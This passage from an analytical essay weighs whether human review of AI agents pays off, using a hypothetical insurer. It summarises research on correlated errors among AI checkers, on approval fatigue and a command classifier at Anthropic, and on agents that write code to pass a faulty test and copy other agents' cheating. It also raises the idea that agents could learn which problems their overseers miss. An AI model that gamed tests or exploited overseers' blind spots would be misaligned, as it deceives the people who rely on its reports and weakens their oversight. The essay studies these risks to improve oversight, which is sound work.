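where *M* is time spent on routine work, *P* is time spent practising on simulated cases, and *d* is the rate at which skills fade. Experience settles at (*M* + *P*)/*d*. Suppose people spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and skills fade by 10% a year. Experience settles at 5. If agents then take over half of the routine work, it drifts down to 3, and every check ends up costing two-thirds more, since cost is inversely proportional to *S*. This happens slowly. After seven years experience has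 fallen only about halfway, to 4, so a firm could cut its junior staff and see little wrong with its reviews for a long time. To prevent the decline, people would have to triple their practice time.

Catalini and colleagues derive the settling point and its effect on cost, but they assume that agents reduce junior work. The assumption is reasonable and has some evidence behind it. They cite research by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI, concentrated where firms used AI to replace work rather than support it. They also cite a study of robotic surgery in which trainees who got less time operating had to pick up the skill in unofficial ways. Juniors are probably losing some work, but there is no evidence yet on whether this will make the experts of 2040 worse at checking.

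The result also depends on holding the checker's wage fixed. In a later extension, Catalini and colleagues assume that pay rises more than proportionally with experience, so a top expert costs more per check than an ordinary one even though she works faster. Taken literally, this assumption reverses the junior-loop result, because losing experience would make checks cheaper. The two claims are consistent if *S* means society's stock of experience in the junior-loop result and a single expert's skill in the extension, but the model uses the same symbol for both.

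The second way is the codifier's curse. When an experienced adjuster overturns one of the agents' refusals and writes down why, she gives the insurer an example for training the next version of the agents, so doing her job well helps make it unnecessary. Experts as a group might do better by keeping their reasoning to themselves, but an expert who refuses to write it down loses the work to one who will.

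Catalini and colleagues present this only in a remark, outside the core model. By their own account, the effect could also be the opposite. They advise companies to collect these records (rejected drafts, near misses, reasons for blocking a decision) because the records make checking cheaper. In the model, cheaper checks make more tasks worth checking, which could increase demand for human checkers for a time.

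They suggest that firms replace the lost apprenticeship by training juniors on simulated cases and rotating them through supervised review. The insurer could probably do this, since it has decades of old claims with known outcomes. But it would pay for the training, and a competitor could then hire the trainee. Simulation is also limited, as Catalini and colleagues point out, because if a simulator can reproduce a task perfectly, a machine can learn the task from it.

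Even if all of this goes well, they don't predict many jobs. They expect firms to check samples, because human time can't grow as fast as machine work, and the value of checking to go to "a progressively narrower set of global super-experts". Their ideal company has very few people with a great deal of expertise. This is probably the most favourable economic argument for human checking as a lasting role, but it supports keeping the task and the office much more than keeping the workforce.

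### Getting a second machine to check the first

The insurer could instead have another AI review the claims. In the model, the cost of a check is then the lower of the human cost and *ξ*/*K*, where *ξ* is the computation the check needs. As *K* grows, *ξ*/*K* falls towards zero, so AI eventually does every check more cheaply than a person would.

If the checker has the same blind spots as the agent, the recorded share of checked work goes up while the real quality goes down. Catalini and colleagues call this false confidence. They represent it by multiplying the rate at which agents drift from what people want by a penalty "much greater than 1" whenever AI checks AI. Their conclusion depends on the size of this penalty, which they assume.

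Suppose the insurer's second AI costs almost nothing and catches half of the mistakes. That leaves mistakes in 1% of claims, so a human review is worth $2.50 and the insurer drops it. If the second AI instead tends to miss the same mistakes as the agents and catches only a tenth, mistakes remain in 1.8% of claims, a review is worth $4.50, and the insurer should keep its reviewers. But if the insurer believes that the second AI catches half, it will drop them and lose $1.50 a claim, or $15,000 a day, and the loss won't appear in its records.

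*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains that a checker can be excellent at finding random mistakes and still miss the ones its own agent tends to make. The natural test of a checker, planting mistakes and counting how many it finds, can therefore mislead. The test has to use the agent's real mistakes, which somebody must first find.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how many errors an automated checker missed. They had a small AI model answer school maths problems and a second model judge each answer without seeing the solutions, which they held back to measure the true error rate. As they repeatedly retrained the small model on corrections, the error rate the system's operator saw stayed at about 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Even without the retraining, the true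 rate was about 13%.

The same cheap checker missed more mistakes as the model under review improved. It let through 12% of the weakest model's mistakes and 55% of a much larger model's, probably because better models make subtler mistakes. A stronger checker let through only about 5% on harder problems, but it also rejected many correct answers, flagging 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. An insurer would need someone to look at those false alarms. The models were fairly old by late 2026, and Rajput and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the exact rates matter less than the gap between 3% and the true figure.

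### How alike the mistakes are

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. So as AI improves, its mistakes may become rarer but harder for another AI to catch.

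A majority vote helps less than one might expect, for the same reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98% of questions.

A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth

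*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the correlation among nine AI judges at 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent judges would almost never all have failed together. Hiring more judges of the same sort barely helps, since the formula never exceeds 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat better figure of 3.5 for a panel of ten, so that even a unanimous verdict from them carries the weight of three or four opinions.

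Models are also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it is their own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found this when six AI models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had produced each one. An insurer that uses one model both to decide claims and to check those decisions should expect the same problem, though it may be stronger or weaker with claims files than with medical images.

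These studies mostly use exam or short-answer questions with known solutions, which probably makes shared mistakes easier to find than in ordinary business. They don't show how often two models would make the same mistakes on insurance claims, but they are reason enough not to assume by default that a second model is an independent check.

### Mistakes that spread

Agents can also become alike while they work by reading what other agents have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, nearly all running OpenAI models. The agents got programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. Their instructions were to report any problem they couldn't solve and not to write code just to satisfy a test. Agents that satisfied the faulty test anyway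 counted as cheating.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When the record also showed that an audit had later reversed the acceptance, 68% still copied the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

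In one experiment, Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission. The reviewer used the same model as the agents under review, yet it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. So a reviewer doesn't always share the blind spots of agents that run on the same model, at least when the cheating breaks a clear written rule. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, nearly always labelled "rejected", cheated too. The bad example still spread because the record that showed the verdict also showed the cheat.

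Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that the system had accepted a cheat. Warnings from honest agents also helped a great deal if they arrived before the system accepted the cheat, but much less afterwards. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all of the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. So it's unclear how often such cheating would happen in an insurance office.

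If something similar happened there, it would undermine the earlier arithmetic, which depends on a stable rate of mistakes. Suppose the insurer dropped its reviewers when mistakes were at 0.5%, and its agents consult a shared file of past decisions. One agent misreads a policy and refuses a claim, the automatic check accepts the refusal, and other agents start to follow it. If mistakes reach 5%, a human review is worth $12.50 a claim, but the insurer no longer has the reviewers who might have noticed the problem.

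### Engineering an independent check

The insurer could pick a checker that makes different mistakes, as Catalini and colleagues recommend when they advise firms to check work with models of different origins. Evidence suggests that this helps. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 mistakes in 30 pieces of code and documents written by one AI model. Two fresh reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the mistakes, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%.

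Song's result isn't decisive. The mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The study is also small, and Song had to discard one batch of reviews because he couldn't confirm where its records came from.

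Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models will fail differently. They used a compression program to measure the patterns shared by 38 models' answers to open-ended questions, then examined the models' mistakes on ten unrelated tests. The most dissimilar pairs shared 48% less failure beyond chance than the most similar pairs, but they still shared some. This is a correlation among existing models, so it doesn't prove that a company could build an independent checker by making its output look different.

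In principle, the insurer could also change what the checker sees. A checker that reads the original documents is more likely to find a mistake than one that reads the agents' summary, and a checker that can't see past decisions can't copy them. Machine checkers may not be independent now, but nothing in this research suggests they can't become more so.

People aren't independent either. The insurer's reviewers learned from the same manual, work under the same manager and read the same summary from the agents. A forged repair invoice that fools the agents may well fool all the reviewers too. The formula for panels also applies to people, so if the reviewers' errors are correlated, ten of them may be worth only three independent ones.

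This matters for the $2.50 above, which assumed that the human reviewer and the second AI miss mistakes independently. The reviewer's value depends less on how good she is than on how much the mistakes she misses differ from the ones the AI misses. She is worth nothing if she catches only mistakes the AI has already caught, and the full $5, as much as if the AI weren't there, if she catches exactly the ones it misses.

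People's mistakes may differ from one another more than AI models' mistakes do. Kim and colleagues cite research by Wenger and Kenett, who found that AI models' answers on creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's answers do. But this is weak evidence that people also vary more in which bad claims they catch. A direct comparison would need people and several AI models to check the same real decisions, and someone to establish afterwards which decisions were wrong.

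The insurer can run a rough version of this comparison itself. It could give reviewers a random 2% of claims, with the original documents but without the AI's verdict. That is 200 claims a day, which would cost $600 and take about two people. Over 20 working days they would review 4,000 claims. Assuming they still catch half of the mistakes, they would find about 36 if the second AI catches a tenth and about 20 if it catches half. That difference is probably large enough to tell the two cases apart, and so to avoid losing $15,000 a day by acting on the wrong one. The insurer would still unknowingly pay claims with forgeries that fool both the reviewers and the AI.

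## How well people supervise machines

In the insurer's arithmetic, the reviewer catches half of the mistakes in the work she reviews. In experiments, people have caught from about two-thirds of mistakes to less than one in seven, and there are good reasons to expect that share to fall as machines improve.

### Less practice and rarer mistakes

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her argument that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need to step in. Operators must still handle the rare and difficult failures, which they have practised least.

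Suppose one of the insurer's reviewers reads 100 claims a day. If the agents get 2% of claims wrong, she sees two mistakes a day. If they get 0.02% wrong, she sees one about every ten weeks, after thousands of correct decisions. She may also lose situation awareness, the psychologists' term for a grasp of what is happening and what it implies. An adjuster who handles a claim herself learns the details as she goes, but a reviewer who only approves the agents' work has to reconstruct them, often in a minute or two.

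How hard it is to supervise a machine depends on what the overseer has to do. The least demanding job that Gaube and colleagues describe is handover, in which the overseer takes control when the machine fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is harder, because the overseer has to notice unaided that an output is wrong. Synergy is harder still, because the overseer has to overrule the machine when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, reliably enough that the pair does better than either would alone.

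### Following a wrong suggestion

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, uses terms from earlier work to describe two errors that people with automation bias make. They make a commission error when they follow a machine's bad advice and an omission error when they miss a problem the machine didn't flag.

Commission errors are easy to produce in a laboratory. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each one, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced ones were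 less affected but still fell from 82% to 46%.

This comparison doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestion. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested that with a real AI system in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked at knee MRI scans from 200 patients and decided whether a ligament had torn. Each did this once with the AI's diagnosis and once without, at least two weeks apart and in random order. Their accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it.

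The clinicians still made 290 mistakes in the 8,000 diagnoses they gave with the AI's help. In 132 of these (45.5%), the clinician had been right without the AI and gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. Wang and colleagues attributed these mistakes to automation bias. They interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all 20 denied that the AI had misled them.

The 45.5% is easy to misread, because the clinicians had made more than 1,000 mistakes without the AI. The AI corrected 833 of them and caused at most 132 new ones. The true number of new mistakes it caused is probably lower, since people don't always give the same answer to the same scan. In a further 0.8% of diagnoses, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one even though the AI was wrong, so some of the switches from right to wrong were probably also due to inconsistency.

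### When a person makes the machine worse

The clinicians did better than the AI as well as better than they had done alone. To see why, let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those mistakes the person corrects, and *f* the share of the machine's correct answers she wrongly overturns. The pair beats the machine if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The figures from Wang and colleagues imply that the AI got 9.1% of the scans wrong. The clinicians corrected about 67% of those mistakes and overturned about 0.66% of the correct answers. So for every 100 scans they removed 6.1 mistakes and added 0.6, which raised accuracy from 90.9% to 96.4%.

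If the AI improved and the clinicians carried on in the same way, they would add more mistakes than they removed once it got fewer than about 1% of scans wrong. In practice they would probably trust a better AI more, overturning fewer of its correct answers but also catching fewer of its mistakes.

The insurance arithmetic left out the cost of overturning correct decisions. If the insurer's reviewers made this mistake as often as the clinicians did, and each mistake also cost $500, a review would be worth about $1.77 instead of $5. The insurer would then drop its reviewers, who cost $3 per review, even at the starting error rate of 2%.

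A person working with AI often does worse than the better of the two would alone. The best evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, who combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. But 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in these the pair did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations. So a pair can do worse than the AI alone, even though the person could simply accept the AI's answer.

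*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier meta-analysis by the same three researchers, found much the same pattern in 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone on decisions, and better on creating content. Pairs outperformed both partners where people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI where it was better than people. This is discouraging for human supervision, since firms tend to automate the work that AI does best.

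The knee study is an exception. The AI was more accurate than the average clinician, but the pair still outperformed the AI alone, probably because the clinicians and the AI made different mistakes. Clinicians working alone were right 77% of the time on the scans the AI got wrong.

The general result has limits. Comparing a pair with its better partner is a harsh standard, because the researcher picks that partner after seeing the results, and an employer may not know in advance which one it will be. Results also varied enormously between experiments, and most participants were doing a task with AI's help, which isn't quite the same as supervising it. Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents find and read the papers. They themselves checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different company or model family check more. They warn that models from different families may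 still make similar errors.

### Whether skills fade

Bainbridge's argument also predicts that people will lose skills they stop using, which is a separate problem from automation leaving juniors with too little practice to become experts. Colonoscopy is a good test of the prediction because doctors can work with AI that points out possible growths on the screen, then go back to working without it.

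Studies conflict on whether using AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopies without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that after clinics in Poland introduced AI, their doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least five millimetres. The six experienced doctors found such a growth in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The seven inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, that rise could easily have been chance.

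The Norwegian result's margin of error includes a drop of about four percentage points, though not one as large as Poland's six. But most of the doctors did only 100 to 300 colonoscopies with AI, and three of the inexperienced ones did no more than 25 afterwards. Skills may take longer than that to fade, as they do in the model by Catalini and colleagues. So the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is much weaker than the evidence for automation bias.

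### Developers who approve almost everything

Software developers have more experience of supervising AI agents than most people. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it, and reviewed the code afterwards. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and took shortcuts such as treating code as correct if it passed its tests. That shortcut would have failed with many of the agents in Vaid's experiments, which wrote code to satisfy a test they could identify as faulty.

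Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask developers for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that these requests led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 97% of the requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone proves little about how closely they checked, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

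Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier that checked each command blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

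The testers would have added little to the classifier because they rarely caught the dangerous commands it missed. They refused only 6 of those 116 commands, about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of the commands it blocked. Using both together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, instead of 89.0% with the classifier alone.

These results call for caution because Anthropic sells the product and designed the classifier. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands. Anthropic's data from real use also suggest that the classifier prevents more harm than human approval. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with human approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker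 because people chose which kind of session to run and an AI model graded the harm.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on several of those plans. The classifier now handles the routine approvals, as the argument for automating supervision predicts, but people still do some of the supervising. Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The change eliminated no supervisory jobs, since the people approving the commands were users.

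Users were much less passive when Claude presented a plan for a whole piece of work, rejecting 39% of plans. Approving or rejecting a plan is one decision rather than one of hundreds, and people know more about what they want than about whether a particular command is safe. Some rejections probably happened because users changed their minds, not because the plan was wrong, but the figure still gives some support to Baum and colleagues' proposal that people supervise agents by setting rules and goals in advance.

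Boredom can also affect supervisors with a light workload. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI teaching assistant and 159 students. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week, but they found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the job more interesting, but they still doubted that it mattered because nothing in the process showed them an effect. The researchers didn't measure how many mistakes the tutors caught, but people rarely stay careful for long in a job they think makes no difference.

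### Policies that depend on the checking

Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and the evidence suggested that people couldn't do what the policies asked. He concludes that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can point to the person in the process instead of fixing the algorithm or giving it up. Agencies and vendors can also use that person to avoid accountability for harm the algorithm causes.

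In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the psychologist Nicolas Spatola reports that people in his research relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers. When such a system later gave bad advice, they were worse at spotting even obvious errors. An office that uses AI to save time may therefore look successful while its staff get worse at checking. Spatola calls human review under these conditions "procedural theater".

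Green's conclusion depends on what agencies would do without the policies, which is hard to observe and probably varies between agencies. If they would use the same algorithms anyway, even weak oversight might prevent some harm. But if an algorithm would not be approved without the promise of a human reviewer, the policy may cause more harm than it prevents.

His proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, avoids the problem by requiring evidence first. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show that its plan for human oversight works, and the public would then have to review and approve the justification democratically. The proposal doesn't rule out individual reviewers. A hospital could cite the knee study in favour of having clinicians check an AI's diagnoses, but a company that relied on developers to approve each command would find little support in Anthropic's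 results.

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that supervising AI agents uses up the attention that good supervision requires and gradually reduces the overseer's skill. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on what users approve, and tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the agents will learn to produce those summaries, which makes careless approval easier. An agent could also learn which problems its overseer is unlikely to notice.

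This is a position paper, so its evidence comes from other research. There is good evidence that people's attention fades during a session, and Anthropic's results add to it. The evidence that supervision causes a lasting loss of skill is weaker, because much of it comes from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervised AI. Whether supervisors lose attention or skill matters because a break can restore attention but not a skill. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues offer no measurements of it.

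They reply to the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions partway through a plan she may not have followed. They also think that agents are improving faster than people can adapt, and that better explanations won't be enough because tired people don't read them carefully. These replies are strongest for agents that ask for many approvals, as Claude Code used to, and weaker for agents that ask for a few important ones.

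### What has helped

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 ways to support overseers, including making them judge before they see the AI's answer, planting errors for them to find, rotating them between tasks and limiting their workload. Researchers have recommended such remedies much more often than they have tested them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that published reviews on the subject mostly proposed remedies without assessing how well they worked.

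If a reviewer records her verdict before seeing the AI's, the AI can't influence her first judgement. The knee study gives a rough idea of the possible gain. On the scans that the AI got wrong, clinicians were right 77% of the time alone and 67% of the time when they could see its diagnosis. But judging alone took them 14 seconds a scan, compared with 9.4 with the AI. Mitchell and colleagues mention early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a company might find it hard to keep this remedy in place.

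A system could instead hide the AI's answer only when it is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues estimated that this would have cut automation bias by 41.7%, but their simulation assumed that clinicians would give the same answers as they had without the AI. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, another simulation, found that hiding predictions helped when people were better than the AI and did harm when the AI was better. Hiding predictions may therefore stop helping as the AI improves.

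Planting errors is better established as a way to measure reviewers' performance than as a way to improve it. Anthropic's experiment was a large test of this kind, and it exposed a problem that approval rates alone could not. The insurer could do the same by slipping 20 wrong decisions into a reviewer's claims each week. Someone who catches half would find about ten, while someone who does no better than Anthropic's testers would find about three. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors should trigger a break, a rotation or retraining, though they warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to aim for the score. Planted errors also have to resemble the agents' real mistakes, and the same is true when a company tests an automated checker.

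Breaks and lighter workloads should help with fatigue, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even near the start of a session, which suggests that rest alone would not have made them good at the job. Asking them fewer questions might have helped more. Rotation between work with and without AI is meant to preserve skill. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss of skill after a period of using AI, but the trial didn't compare doctors who rotated with doctors who used AI throughout, so it can't show whether rotation helps.

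*Check the box!*, a study of hiring, found that how thoroughly people verified an AI tool's recommendations affected the quality of their decisions. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that, also in hiring, separate ratings on several factors helped people more than a single overall score. Reminding them that they were responsible for the final decision did not help. If that result holds elsewhere, companies can't make reviewers effective just by naming them as responsible for a decision.

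### Remove the person or redesign the job

In *Automation Rights* (2024), the legal scholar Orly Lobel argues that where AI outperforms human decision-makers, people should have a right to demand it and organisations should have a duty to use it. In some cases she would have the law prohibit human intervention. She thinks critics hold AI to an absolute standard while ignoring how badly people do, and proposes comparing the two on performance, access, how easily decisions can be explained and failures traced, prospects for improvement, and liability. She treats job losses as a separate question, and wants governments to deal with them through retraining, taxation and social welfare.

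Her argument needs the further premise that the machine alone does better than the machine with a person, not just better than the person. In the knee study the AI was more accurate than the average clinician, but removing the clinicians would have raised the error rate from 3.6% to 9.1%. Her main example has a similar weakness. Aircraft may fly as little as a thousand feet apart vertically if they are on autopilot, and she presents this as a rule that takes people out of the loop. But the pilots remain on board, trained and able to take over, so the rule automates the flying without removing the pilot's role.

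The evidence that people are most useful in unusual cases is weaker than it might seem, so those cases may not count against Lobel's view. *Confirmation bias* describes experiments from 2021 in which people working with AI did no better than AI alone on examples unlike those the AI had learned from, in any of three difficult tasks.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude the opposite, that developers and employers should redesign the job around what people can do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, similarly urge lawmakers to regulate the whole system of person and machine instead of just inserting a person. This view also assumes that redesign can improve people's performance enough to justify its cost, which nobody has shown for AI agents. Anthropic's testers would have had to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the company's classifier. Some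 of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues list also give part of the job to machines, including automated checks before human review and "guardian agents" that look for signs that the overseer is tiring.

Redesigning the job would also make each review more expensive. Suppose the insurer reviews only the riskiest 1,000 claims a day, has reviewers judge each one before they see the AI's verdict, and sets aside a fifth of their time for practice without AI. If a review takes ten minutes instead of five, the insurer needs 26 reviewers instead of about ten, and each review costs $7.50 instead of $3. Even if reviewers never overturned a correct decision, they would have to catch more than half of the mistakes in these claims for the insurer to pay for the redesigned job, because a review is worth only $7.50 when they catch half.

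## Who answers when something goes wrong

An insurer can dismiss its reviewers if they cost more than the mistakes they catch, but it must still deal with the customers whose claims its AI agents wrongly refuse. Many people expect this to keep human supervisors in work whatever a review costs. IBM taught its trainees in 1979 that a computer can never be accountable and so must never make a management decision, a principle that Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* quotes to introduce a recent law. In full, the argument goes:

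1. Someone must answer for the harm an AI system does.
2. Only a human being can answer.
3. Whoever answers must have supervised the system.
4. So human supervisors must remain.

After the evidence on how badly people check machines, the argument has an obvious appeal, because it would protect even supervisors who catch nothing.

### When nobody seems responsible

The case for holding someone responsible is strongest in war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned; it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow thinks an army that can hold nobody responsible treats its enemies like vermin. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects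 to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame for the deaths they cause.

People demand less accountability in ordinary life. New Zealand has compensated accident victims from a public scheme since 1974 and in return bars most of them from suing for compensation, so they get money without anyone having to justify what happened. People probably accept this arrangement more readily for a fall from a ladder than for a refused insurance claim, because the refusal looks like somebody's decision.

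Even when people want someone to answer for a failure, it may be hard to find anyone who can fairly be held responsible. Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The maker or operator of a machine traditionally answers for what it does. But if a machine learns as it runs, they cannot predict its behaviour even in principle, and Matthias concluded that they cannot fairly be held responsible for it. He thought society must then either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the gap.

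Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion by considering each party who might be blamed. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes picks the wrong target, in which case whoever sent it into battle accepted the risk. Blaming the programmers for a weapon that learns would also be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Armies already hold commanding officers responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, but a shell doesn't choose its target, and the more the weapon chooses its own, the less fair it is to blame the officer.

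The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that punishing a machine requires making it suffer in a way that would leave people feeling they had seriously wronged it if it proved innocent. Without such suffering, docking its wages or dismantling it wouldn't count as punishment. Cogley calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too young to bear responsibility.

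He concludes that armies should not use these weapons, which does little for supervisors' jobs. He grants that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat becomes too fast for people and enemies learn to jam the communication links. He also points out that a pilot who fires because an AI has labelled an aircraft hostile is relying on the AI's judgement. The insurer's reviewer is in the same position if she sees only the agents' summary.

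But the insurer would struggle to use Matthias's excuse. It can't predict which claims its agents will wrongly refuse or pay, but if they get 2% wrong, it can predict about 200 mistakes a day. Agents that apply the company's own policy are also more like Sparrow's artillery shell than his aircraft, although agents that copy one another's cheating, as in Vaid's experiments, are somewhat less like the shell.

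### Companies and machines as persons

Companies are a counterexample to the claim that only a human being can be held accountable. They pay damages, lose licences and publish apologies, although they can't suffer and need people to explain their actions.

Whether holding a company liable fills the responsibility gap depends on which gap is meant. Philosophers have distinguished four: there may be no one to blame, no one who can explain a decision to the people it harmed, no official whom the public can question, or no one who feels obliged to prevent the harm. A company can employ people to give explanations and answer officials' questions. But blaming a company is much less satisfying than blaming a person, and liability prevents harm only if someone inside the company cares about losing money. So accountability still requires people in the weaker sense that someone behind the company must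 have something to lose, though these people may be shareholders who supervise nothing.

A legislature could make an AI system a legal person, as companies already are. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make them liable for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea the next year, and the Commission did not pursue it. A common objection is that a maker could escape liability by shifting it to a machine that has no money to pay. Legislators could require the machine to hold assets or insurance, but then those would protect the victims, and personhood would add little.

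The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to AI, as well as to animals and parts of the natural environment.

Company law might still offer a way around human accountability. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes a method from the legal scholar Shawn Bayern. Someone sets up a limited liability company, signs an agreement that commits it to do whatever an AI system decides, and then withdraws, leaving a legal person with no human members. An American model law dissolves such a company after 90 consecutive days without members, though Fagan notes that this isn't mandatory. He thinks existing law probably prohibits entities without human managers, and that courts could often hold the founder responsible anyway.

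Fagan worries more about AI systems whose owner nobody can trace, including agents that other agents created without being instructed to. He would apply the rule for abandoned property, under which the first person to gain access and take custody becomes the owner. If ownership isn't worth the trouble, he would have governments or charities offer a bounty. The new owner would owe tax on the system's income, so the law can make someone answerable after the fact even if they had no part in building or supervising the system.

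### Paying for what nobody watched

Courts have long made people pay for harm they couldn't have prevented. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays when an employee negligently injures someone at work, however carefully the employer chose and supervised her. Under strict liability, someone who keeps a tiger or blasts rock pays for the injuries that result, even after taking every precaution. An insurer owes the money on a valid claim because it promised to pay, whether a person or a machine denied the claim.

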